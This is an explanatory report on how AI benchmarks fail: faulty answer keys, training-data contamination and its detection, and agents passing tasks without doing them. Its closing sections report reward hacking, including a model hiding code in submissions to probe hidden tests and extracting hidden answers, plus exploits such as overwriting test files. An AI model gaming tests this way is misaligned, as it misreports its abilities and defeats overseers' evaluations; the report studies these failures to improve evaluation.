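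Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the faults as "small but critical errors" and reports that correcting them raised every model's scores but left the rankings similar. This would be expected if all models fail the broken problems about equally often. Someone using the old version only to pick the stronger of two models would usually have chosen correctly.

Broken items still make it harder to tell models apart, because they shrink the differences between scores. If 42% of items are broken and no model passes them, models with true scores of 60% and 70% will score 34.8% and 40.6%, so the gap falls from 10 points to 5.8. By the power calculation used earlier, an evaluator would need 353 items per model to detect the 10-point gap, close to the 350 in FrontierMath, but about 1,090 to detect the 5.8-point gap.

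The best score on SWE-Bench Pro is above the ceiling that its broken tasks would seem to set. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, only 65.9% are sound, yet the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Low-coverage tests explain some of the excess, because they make tasks easier to pass than they should be. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks.

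That leaves roughly 180 tasks whose main fault would probably make correct work fail. A model that passed every other task would score 75%, but the best model scored 80.3%, so at least 36 of its passes must have come from these 180 tasks. It may have guessed the missing detail, worked it out from the project's conventions or remembered the original fix. Many "broken" tasks are evidently unfair but not impossible, so evaluators should not treat the share of sound tasks as a hard limit on scores.

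### Errors that an audit of failures misses

For the Verified audit, OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. This is an efficient way to find tests that reject correct work, but it will miss most tests that accept wrong work, because models pass those.

Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, but 40 of the passes are wrong fixes that weak tests accepted, and 40 of the 100 failures are correct fixes that overly strict tests rejected. The model has solved 400 tasks, so its score of 80% happens to be right. An auditor who checks only the failures finds the 40 rejected fixes and raises the score to 88%, which is 8 percentage points too high even though each correction was justified.

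METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Not all of those rejections were about style, which is evidence that the tests also err in the other direction, by passing faulty fixes. OpenAI's audit and METR's study examined different tasks for different reasons, and neither measures the net error in a model's score.

Weak tests are also harder to notice than overly strict ones. When a test is too strict, many models fail it with the same error message, and somebody eventually asks why. A pass on a weak test looks like any other pass, so an auditor has to compare the tests with each requirement in the description, or write a deliberately incomplete fix and see whether it passes.

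The filter for SWE-Bench Pro covered all the public tasks, including those that models passed, and it led reviewers to some low-coverage tests. But only the 286 flagged tasks got a deeper review. If the filter missed broken tasks among the other 445, both of OpenAI's counts are too low.

A random sample of the unflagged tasks would help settle this. If engineers examined 60 of the 445 and found 3 broken, the best estimate would be that the filter had overlooked about 22 broken tasks. If they found none, they could be fairly confident that no more than about 5% of the unflagged tasks, again about 22, were broken. Sixty reviews would be a modest addition to an audit in which five engineers examined each of 286 tasks.

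### Human and AI reviewers

In the two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers and agents examined the same 286 tasks. The engineers judged 249 of them broken, and the agents 200. When the agents had assigned a type of defect, the engineers' judgements overlapped with it in 74% of cases. The engineers chose several defects for one task more often than the agents did.

The engineers and the agents differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI concludes that its agents are conservative and undercount overlapping faults. If so, the agents most often miss low-coverage tests, the fault that inflates scores.

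The engineers' higher count isn't necessarily more accurate. They knew the purpose of the audit, and every task they saw had already been flagged, so they may have expected to find something wrong. "Not broken" wasn't the most common label for any of the 286 tasks. If OpenAI had mixed in some unflagged tasks without telling the engineers, it could have measured how often they find fault with an ordinary task.

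In this comparison, OpenAI's agents could run code and look at how earlier attempts had failed, and a researcher checked their conclusions. The single language model that missed most of the vague descriptions in the SWE-rebench V2 team's trial could not investigate in this way.

For mathematics, AI assistance seems to have made a bigger difference. Human second reviews of FrontierMath suggested an error rate of 5%, while the AI-assisted review led to an estimate of 42%. About a third of the problems had been flagged in May, and the human check that followed did not reduce that share.

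One likely reason is that a reader can approve a wrong answer key without noticing anything odd, whereas someone who solves the problem gets a different answer and has to find out why. Few reviewers have time to solve every FrontierMath problem from scratch, but a strong model can attempt all of them many times. If it keeps getting the same answer to a problem and the key has a different one, a mathematician can check that problem for an error.

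Ballon and colleagues saw a similar effect in Omni-MATH. After the mathematician had read the whole set twice, the team set aside the tagged problems and had two AI graders mark GPT-5's answers to the remaining 4,181. The graders disagreed on 338 answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these. The dataset was at fault in 14 of them. Eleven had a wrong or incomplete answer in the key, and three had a question whose ambiguity became clear only when someone tried to solve it.

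In one of these, the task is to find all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 9² + 2² = 85, which is 5 × 17. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers all the solutions, and a grader that followed the key marked the answer wrong.

If the same share holds for all 338 disagreements, about 47 more problems are faulty, or 1.1% of those the mathematician had cleared. The true number is probably higher, because this check could find a wrong answer key only if the two graders disagreed about one particular model's answer.

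This method works only when models are good enough to solve the items. In 2024, all the models that Epoch tested on FrontierMath failed nearly every problem, so a failure on a faulty problem looked the same as any other. Errors in very hard benchmarks may go unnoticed while scores are low, which is when commentators are most likely to cite those scores as evidence of what AI cannot do.

AI reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the models under test. A reviewer built on a similar model may misread a task in the same way and conclude that the description is faulty. Running the same reviewer several times, as OpenAI did, removes random errors but not shared ones. An evaluator could reduce the risk by using models from several developers and having people make the final decision.

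### Auditors with a stake in the result

OpenAI, which sells coding models, carried out both coding audits. It filtered the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by whether its own o3 model failed them, so a faulty task that o3 passed but a competitor's model failed would not have been among the 138. If evaluators dropped only the faulty tasks that OpenAI found, they would remove tasks that unfairly lower the scores of models resembling o3 but keep some that unfairly lower the scores of other models.

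The timing of the second audit is also a reason for suspicion. In OpenAI's own launch table of April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.3%. OpenAI published its case against the benchmark about three months later.

The findings still deserve to be taken seriously. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, so both audits contradicted its own earlier judgement. More importantly, a company with a commercial interest may choose which benchmarks to audit, but it can't easily invent faults in public tests. Anyone can confirm, for example, that Pylint's tests import a function the description never names.

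Epoch audited its own benchmark, which OpenAI had funded. The corrections raised everyone's scores, including OpenAI's, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. These results don't suggest that Epoch favoured OpenAI. But all but twelve of the problems in the new version are private, so outsiders can't check whether Epoch's 135 corrections are right, or how many errors remain in the 203 problems it left unchanged.

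## Has the model already seen the test?

Even an item with a correct answer key is a poor test if the model was trained on it. Reusing old material adds to this risk, and Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that even new benchmarks are soon copied into repositories, forums and derivative datasets, which makes it hard for developers to keep them out of their training data.

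### What a model can be exposed to

A forum post might contain only the clock question about a train that leaves at 14:35 and travels for 2 hours 50 minutes, which would make the wording familiar to a model without revealing the solution. If the post also gives the answer, 17:25, the model can reply from memory. An answer can also leak without its question. For example, a software project's release notes may describe exactly the change that a coding benchmark requires, even if the people who wrote them had never heard of the benchmark.

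A model may also see a paraphrase of a test question. For example, a worksheet might include a question about when a film ends if it starts at 2:35 pm and runs for 170 minutes. A model that learns to solve this has also learned to solve the train question, even though the wording is different.

Finally, the training data might include thousands of other timetable questions with answers in 24-hour format. This would give the model an advantage over an equally capable one that never practised the format, though it isn't contamination in the usual sense because none of the questions is a test item. In 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues called a related practice "training on the test task".

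Auditors can look for exposure in several ways:

| Method | What the auditor needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Search for overlapping text | The training data | The data contained some of the item's text. |
| Look for a canary string | The training data or the model's replies | The model trained on a document that contained the string. |
| Measure how predictable the items are | The probabilities the model gives to each word | The model finds the items unusually easy to predict, perhaps because it has seen them. |
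| Test for a preference for the published order | The same probabilities | The model trained on the benchmark with its items in that order. |
| Write fresh twins of the items | New items of equal difficulty | The model does better on the published items than on equivalent ones. |
| Compare items from before and after the training cut-off | Dated items and a known cut-off | The model does worse on items it can't have seen, though these may also be harder. |
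| Prompt for recall | A model that answers questions | The model has memorised an item or its solution. |

A negative result from any of these methods doesn't prove that a model is clean. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, adds that detection can find only past contamination, so a benchmark that is clean today may still end up in next year's training data.

### Searching the training data

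Developers usually search for runs of identical text. OpenAI looked for 13 matching words in a row for GPT-3 and 50 matching characters for GPT-4. Its GPT-3 search flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks. Using a similar method, Meta reported significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU for Llama 2. Some overlaps are harmless. For example, a reading-comprehension item that quotes an encyclopedia article will match that article in the training data even if the question and answer don't appear there.

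Text search also misses paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how many paraphrased test items appear in training data. They searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's published training data, made up of a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data for later training stages. Software converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then picked out the training items closest to each test item. A language model judged whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item.

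By this definition, Olmo's data contained duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

The 75.9% is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. Spiesberger and colleagues checked up to 100 candidates per problem in each of five datasets and counted a problem if the judge accepted any of them as a duplicate. If the judge wrongly accepted just 1% of candidates, and its errors were independent, 100 candidates would produce at least one false duplicate for 63% of problems. In a manual check, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5%, so the result depends heavily on a stronger model's re-examination of the flagged pairs. The judge also missed many real duplicates, which is why Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds. A safer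 figure is 28.4%, the share of CodeForces problems whose single closest match was a duplicate.

Some of these duplicates are just standard exercises. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which anyone learning to program is likely to write at some point.

They also found that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the data for one of Olmo's training stages. Olmo's developers had run a decontamination procedure and reported ZebraLogic scores. They have since corrected the error.

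Developers can search their training data for a benchmark's canary string, a unique random text, and filter out documents that contain it. A model that can reproduce the string must have trained on such a document, because it could not have guessed a random string. Canary strings don't help when someone copies the questions without the string, or when the questions were public before the benchmark existed.

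### Testing what the model finds predictable

Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they look for traces in the model. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and text from its training data tends to get higher probabilities. One well-known test, Min-K% Prob, looks only at the least likely tokens in a text:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

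Here the sum runs over E, the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. New text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns low probabilities, but such words are rare in text it has memorised.

Simple text is predictable even if the model has never seen it, which makes it hard to tell whether a test was in the training data. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on open models with known training data. Min-K% scored a dataset the model had seen higher than one it hadn't only 60% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that the method gets worse when the training data contained a paraphrase of the test.

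Oren and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by testing the order of the items. Many benchmarks list their items in an arbitrary order, so a model that has never seen the file should have no preference for it. The auditor measures the probability the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then to m random shuffles. If b of the shuffles are at least as probable as the published order, the p-value is:

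p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of 99 shuffles, p is 0.01. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) mentions that this test, unlike most detectors, has a known rate of false alarms. But it can't identify which items the model memorized, and it detects nothing if the developer shuffled the items before training.

CoDeC, a more recent method, tests whether a model predicts an item more easily after seeing a few others from the same dataset. These examples usually help if the model has never seen the dataset, but they add little and can even interfere if it has memorised the text. CoDeC's score is the share of items for which the examples make the model less confident.

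### How often the detectors are right

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC and two versions of another method, dataset inference, on 25 open models. Dataset inference compares the suspect items with similar ones that the model has definitely not seen, and combines weak signals from many items into one statistical test. If auditors have no unseen items, the "post-hoc" version uses a language model to write them.

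Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct. CoDeC's failures were clearest in a test on the Pile, a public text collection, where the researchers knew which parts each model had trained on. CoDeC flagged all 32 cases as seen, but only 16 of them were.

Ordinary dataset inference got 28 of the same 32 cases right, but did worse on real benchmarks. The model OLMo 2 had trained on GSM8K's training questions but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test, yet the method flagged all three. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test questions in MMLU and DROP differ in style or difficulty, and that the method picked up this difference rather than exposure.

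Post-hoc inference was often wrong because it had too little text. When the researchers gave it 2,000 documents from each part of the Pile, roughly the size of a benchmark, 12 of its 32 results were correct. When they gave it nearly all the text, 23 were correct.

Detection is even harder with current frontier models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detectors and found that signs of exposure fade with further training. In some settings, most of the detectors performed close to chance. Many companies also no longer let outsiders see token probabilities.

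Lau and colleagues therefore designed a version of the CoDeC idea that needs only the model's next token. They compare the model's predictions with and without extra examples, counting how often the examples correct a wrong prediction or spoil a right one. In a patent text that a small open model had seen in training, the examples corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11. In a newer patent, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1.

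On 11 open models, CoDeC ranked seen datasets above unseen ones 95% of the time. However, all the unseen datasets were newer than the models, so the researchers concede that it may partly have detected differences in topic or style. CoDeC also could not tell a benchmark's training questions from its test questions, which is harder than ranking whole datasets.

Lau and colleagues then tried the method on five commercial models, with at most 3,200 requests per evaluation. It depends on prefill, where the auditor writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly answered as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token about 1% of the time. The results for Kimi and two DeepSeek models were unclear, because datasets the models had probably seen scored close to datasets from 2026. Some companies have withdrawn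 prefill for newer models. Lau and colleagues conclude that such evidence can't prove on its own that a developer trained on particular data.

### Comparing scores on old and new items

Auditors can also compare a model's scores on the original test with its scores on new, similar problems. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little sign of a drop.

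This comparison measures the effect on the score, which is what most people want to know, but it needs many items. With 1,000 problems in each set, a fall from 90% to 87% is barely statistically significant. The new problems also have to be as hard as the originals, or the auditor will mistake extra difficulty for contamination. *LastingBench* (2025) describes a related method, PaCoST, which compares the model's confidence on each original item with its confidence on a matched counterpart, and treats higher confidence on the originals as a possible sign of contamination.

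An auditor can check for exposure without writing new items if the existing ones are dated. Suppose a model with a training cut-off of June 2025 solves 70% of contest problems from the first half of that year but only 55% from the second half. The later problems may have been harder. A second model of similar ability, with a cut-off in December, can help to check this. If its score falls only from 70% to 68% on the same problems, greater difficulty probably explains about 2 points of the first model's 15-point drop, and exposure probably explains most of the rest.

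### OpenAI's probing of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 almost impossible tasks among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, so it asked models directly what they remembered of the benchmark's tasks. One of the 31 is from Django, a framework for building websites. That task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter of that name from around Django 4.1 or 4.2. Django's release notes describe the change.

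To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI chose these models to exclude reasoning models, and acknowledges that they probably differ in capability. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, original fix and tests, then had up to 15 turns to get information about the task from the other model. It could change the instructions, the question or the opening words of the reply, and adapt its approach to earlier replies.

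After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 had access to the fix and might have revealed it, so a second judge checked the strong cases for such leaks. OpenAI staff then read the strong examples that the company published.

All three models reproduced the original fix or specific details of the task text for at least some tasks:

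- **GPT-5.2** received part of a task description, which said that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It named the right class and method and gave the exact new condition, which also covers a missing password.
- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task identifier. It described the bug, which let usernames end in a line break, and reproduced the corrected pattern for checking usernames.
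- **Claude Opus 4.5** received a short description of a change to the astronomy library Astropy. It named the right file and method and quoted the affected code, including a comment, word for word.

The Claude example is weaker evidence than the other two. The original fix only deleted code, and Claude quoted the deleted code. A model could know that code from any copy of Astropy from before the fix, and it would see the same lines during the test. The question also revealed that the fix stopped an automatic conversion. Claude's reply shows that it remembered Astropy's code, but not that it knew the solution in advance.

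OpenAI's examples show that models remember some tasks, but OpenAI didn't report how many tasks fell into each grade. It also didn't report a test on tasks newer than the models, which would have shown how often the judges mistake a good guess for a memory. Its results on SWE-Bench Pro partly make up for this. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But Pro's fixes are much longer, which makes them harder to reproduce or guess.

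### Why recall doesn't measure inflation

A model that remembers an item might have solved it anyway. Let c be the share of items that a model has been exposed to, p₁ its success rate on those items, and p₀ the success rate it would have had on them without exposure. Then:

inflation = c × (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 60% of a benchmark but would have solved 95% of those items without help. Even if it now answers all of them correctly, its score rises by only 3 percentage points. Another model has memorised 10% of the answers, all to items it could not have solved. Its score rises by 10 points, although a recall test would detect far less contamination than in the first model.

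OpenAI's probing provides some evidence about c for SWE-bench Verified but none about p₀. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if GPT-5.2 passed all of them from memory, they added 6.2 points to its score. Memory may have helped with other tasks too.

Those 31 points of evidence are hard to interpret for another reason. OpenAI considered such tasks almost impossible because their tests or descriptions were faulty. A model may be able to write a good fix and still need to remember a name like `edit_only` to pass. In that case, remembering the name makes up for the unfair test, and a pass reflects the model's ability better than a failure would. But it distorts comparisons between models, because an equally capable model that doesn't remember the name fails.

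To measure p₁ − p₀, researchers have to control exposure themselves. Singh created 2,048 groups of small programming tasks. In each task, the model had to choose one of four values, and nothing in the task revealed which was right. He trained two versions of each model, giving each version the answers to a different half of the tasks, to compare performance on the same task with and without exposure.

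Without exposure, the models were right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised their accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. When Singh reworded the tasks, the gains barely changed. When he also changed the structure around the task, such as the layout of the database, the gains were 2.8 to 5.6 points.

These gains are small given that each version saw every answer in its half 64 times in training, so exposure doesn't guarantee that a model will use what it saw. The exact numbers don't carry over to real benchmarks, though. Singh reduced the strength of the added training before testing, which affects the size of the gains. His models also could only guess when they hadn't seen the answers, whereas a frontier model can solve many real items unaided.

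Spiesberger and colleagues ran a more realistic experiment with MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories. They mixed paraphrases of some items into training data at a rate of 4 in 10,000, their estimate of how often such duplicates occur naturally. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on the MuSR items they had left out. The experiment shows that such exposure could raise a score, but it isn't evidence that Olmo's score was raised this way, because they had found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched.

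In a related experiment with a much higher dose, scores rose by about 20 points on MuSR but stayed flat on a similar benchmark of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization", since the model seems to have learned the benchmark and not the broader skill. The comparison is weak because the model scored 28% on the detective puzzles, where guessing gives about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show any improvement.

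### The dispute over EVMbench

In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which tests whether agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain). OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on the exploit tasks, up from 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier.

Less than two weeks later, OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, published a critical review of EVMbench. Most of the vulnerabilities in the benchmark come from public audit contests held in 2024 and 2025. OpenZeppelin gives training cut-offs of May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, and concludes that these models' training data probably included many of the audit reports. EVMbench blocks web access during the test, but this doesn't remove information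 learned in training. It also includes a canary string, but this can't help with reports that were public long before the benchmark was released.

This argument shows that the models could have seen the answers. OpenZeppelin doesn't report prompting them to recall the answers or estimating how much any exposure affected their scores. It also has a commercial interest, because it sells security audits and is developing its own AI tools.

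OpenZeppelin then examined audits dated after August 2025, which the models were least likely to have seen, and judged four flaws listed as serious to be invalid. One was that a trader could cancel the same order twice and receive two refunds. OpenZeppelin says the contract erases the owner's address at the first cancellation and refuses to cancel an order without an owner. If it is right, a model that correctly ignores this supposed flaw loses marks in the detection test. OpenZeppelin looked only at the newest part of the benchmark, so we can't tell from its review whether the older items are more accurate.

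OpenAI's announcement describes the vulnerabilities as "historical and publicly documented". Its list of limitations doesn't mention the disputed items or the possibility that models may have seen the vulnerabilities in training. It gives the total as 117, while OpenZeppelin counted 120 in March, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, ran a test that comes closer to settling the question. They estimate that about 36 of the 40 audits predate August 2025, which leaves too few newer ones for a useful comparison. So they collected 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026, by which time developers had released or finished training every model in the study. Five agent setups tried to reproduce each attack, and all 110 attempts failed.

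Contamination is only one possible explanation for the striking contrast with 71%. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were stricter. Agents had to work with a copy of the real blockchain, obtain the necessary funds and make a profit, without hints. The results on finding flaws don't fit a simple account of memorisation either, because the best agent found 65% of the flaws in the new attacks, compared with 47.5% in EVMbench. If memory had been the main reason for the EVMbench scores, the new flaws should have been harder to find, unless they were easier in some other way. Nobody has yet shown how much exposure raised the scores.

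### Keeping the test out of training

Exposure is hard to detect reliably, so benchmark builders have good reason to prevent it. The simplest way is to keep the questions and answers private. But an evaluator who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send the company the questions, which stay private only if the company doesn't keep them or train on them. The answers are safer because the evaluator can grade the model's replies elsewhere.

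Benchmark builders can encrypt the files they publish and post the password beside them, so that people can open the files but an ordinary web crawler collects only unreadable text. OpenAI recommends password protection and strict filtering for canary strings. Neither prevents someone from decrypting the items and posting them on a forum. An agent can also look up the answers to public items during the test, which is a separate problem from training on them.

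A held-out set like the one for SWE-Bench Pro reveals overfitting only if the gap between a model's scores on the public and held-out tasks is large enough. For a model that scores about 50% on Pro, the gap would have to be roughly 5 percentage points to be statistically significant. Because the held-out tasks come from different projects, a gap might only mean that those projects are harder. A much larger gap for one model than for its rivals would be more suspicious.

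Testing a model on held-out items from the same source is a good way to detect memorised answers, but it may miss shallow generalisation, where the model has learned the benchmark's peculiarities. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of MuSR, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about the same on the other. An auditor comparing the halves would have found no gap and might have concluded that the model had not seen the test.

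Because LiveCodeBench keeps adding dated problems, evaluators can limit a model's score to those published after its training cut-off. This requires an honest and precise cut-off date, which some developers, including those of Kimi-k2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, don't publish. Evaluators can use the model's release date instead, as Peng and colleagues did, but a new model then has almost no eligible problems on the day it comes out. New problems may also be variations on old ones. Because the set changes, a score of 60% this spring may not mean the same as 60% last autumn, so evaluators should compare models on problems from the same period.

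In July 2026, NIST started AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme of blind tests. It keeps the test data in a closed environment that developers can't access. The first three tasks involve image analysis and, according to PYMNTS, cover quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. Researchers can contribute a dataset and learn how leading models perform on it, and developers can submit a model and see how it compares with others.

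Participation is voluntary, and NIST (2026) describes the programme as still in the first of four phases. NIST plans to add language tasks later. For now, AITE can't help with disputes over coding or mathematics benchmarks, and NIST warns against using the early results to predict performance in other applications.

### The price of secrecy

If EVMbench had been private, OpenZeppelin could not have challenged its four flaws. Outsiders would have had to rely on its owner to find the errors, as they did with FrontierMath.

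Whether to keep a benchmark's items secret depends on whether contamination or a faulty answer key would do more damage. Contamination is the greater danger for a popular coding benchmark, because developers train on public code and compete over small differences in score. For a little-known benchmark, a faulty answer key may be the bigger risk, and publishing the items will help expose the errors.

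Builders can also let an independent reviewer check part of a private test, such as 50 randomly chosen items, under a confidentiality agreement. If 5 of them were faulty, the error rate for the whole benchmark would probably be between about 3% and 22%. Even that rough estimate would cast doubt on a builder's claim of a 1% error rate.

The builder can also publish the items after a year or two, once it has replaced them. To guard against quiet changes before then, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the original file on the first day. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and altering even one answer would produce a different code. Outsiders could then confirm that the released items are the ones used to test the models, and recalculate old scores if they find errors. The drawback is that the builder must pay for a new set each time, which for expert-written benchmarks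 like FrontierMath means hiring dozens of mathematicians again.

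## Does a pass mean the task was done?

An agent can pass a task without doing it, even if the answer key is correct and the task never appeared in its training data. For example, τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable airline ticket. An agent passes these tasks if it leaves the booking database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can pass them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

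### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for trusting a pass. Under task validity, an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability that the benchmark targets. Under outcome validity, the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent solved the task. Together:

capability ⇔ task success ⇔ pass

The do-nothing agent breaks the first link because it reaches the right outcome, an unchanged database, without any knowledge of ticket rules. The clock benchmark's program breaks the second link because it accepts any reply containing "17:25", even a list of every minute in the hour. Both links must hold in both directions, so tests that reject correct work also violate outcome validity.

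After studying 17 popular agent benchmarks and earlier reports of faults in them, Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its 43 checks fall into three parts:

| Part | What benchmark builders should do |
|---|---|
| Task validity (10 checks) | Specify tool versions, and stop the test if an outside service fails. Clear leftover data between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and freeze the environment. Verify the answer key and the setup, ideally with a program that solves each task automatically, and investigate odd results in pilot runs. |
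| Outcome validity (20 checks) | For text answers, accept equivalent wordings but not guesses or lists of every possible answer. For AI judges, show that they are accurate, consistent and hard to manipulate. For code, have people check the tests, and cover unusual inputs. For changes to a database or computer, allow every valid end state and check that nothing else changed. |
| Reporting (13 checks) | Publish the data and harness, and guard against contamination. Define the capability, estimate the effect of known flaws, report statistical significance, and include human and do-nothing baselines. |

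Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and none met every reporting criterion. The table shows how much some of the flaws could distort scores. It includes flaws in CVE-Bench, which Zhu and colleagues revised as a separate case study.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |
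| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Doing nothing passes the impossible requests, and printing the whole database passes some others | An agent can score 40% without the capability |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The grader looked for a command in a log without checking that it ran, and agents could contact a supposedly off-limits server directly | About 33 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
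| WebArena (web browsing) | The graders ignored irrelevant text and accepted some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (tasks in the Chrome browser) | Websites had changed since the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

The figures for SWE-Lancer and τ-bench show how much an agent could score without doing the tasks, but they aren't evidence that any model on a leaderboard got its score that way. The figures for KernelBench and CVE-Bench are more worrying because they come from re-examining agents' actual work. The OSWorld figure looks like an upper limit. Thirteen of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%) were broken, so the agent would have had to solve all 13 to gain 28 points.

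Zhu and colleagues covered only benchmarks in use up to March 2025, and later versions may be better. But similar faults keep turning up. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found ways to score highly on eight prominent agent benchmarks without solving the tasks. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites an audit in which 16% of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks were exploitable.

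Some builders now use the checklist during development. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) ran pilot tests that exposed shortcuts, then closed them. A separate agent calculates the scores on data that the agent under test can't reach. The paper acknowledges that it still lacks a baseline from human researchers.

### How reward hacking affects METR's estimates

METR's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Reward hacking can inflate this number a lot. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 hours when human reviewers excluded successes that came from reward hacking.

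According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each task six times and uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then examine the flagged runs before METR finalizes the scores.

In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It counted a run as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested on the same basic harness.

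METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An ordinary pass rate would be less sensitive to this choice. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, and 10 of those passes are disputed. Its score is 60% if the disputed passes count as failures, 67% if the evaluator discards them, and 70% if they count as successes.

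METR's estimates vary more because they come from a curve fitted to success rates. In its basic form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, an agent with a horizon of 11.3 hours succeeds on about 45% of attempts at 16-hour tasks, and an agent with a horizon of 270 hours succeeds on about 84%. The second agent's horizon is 24 times as long, but its success rate is less than twice as high. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, so a few disputed runs on the longest tasks can change the estimate substantially.

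Counting a cheating run as a failure or a success also assumes that the model would have got the same result honestly. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so that isn't neutral either. The figure of 11.3 hours is the most cautious of the three, but even it would be too high if reviewers missed some of the cheating.

METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. It relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

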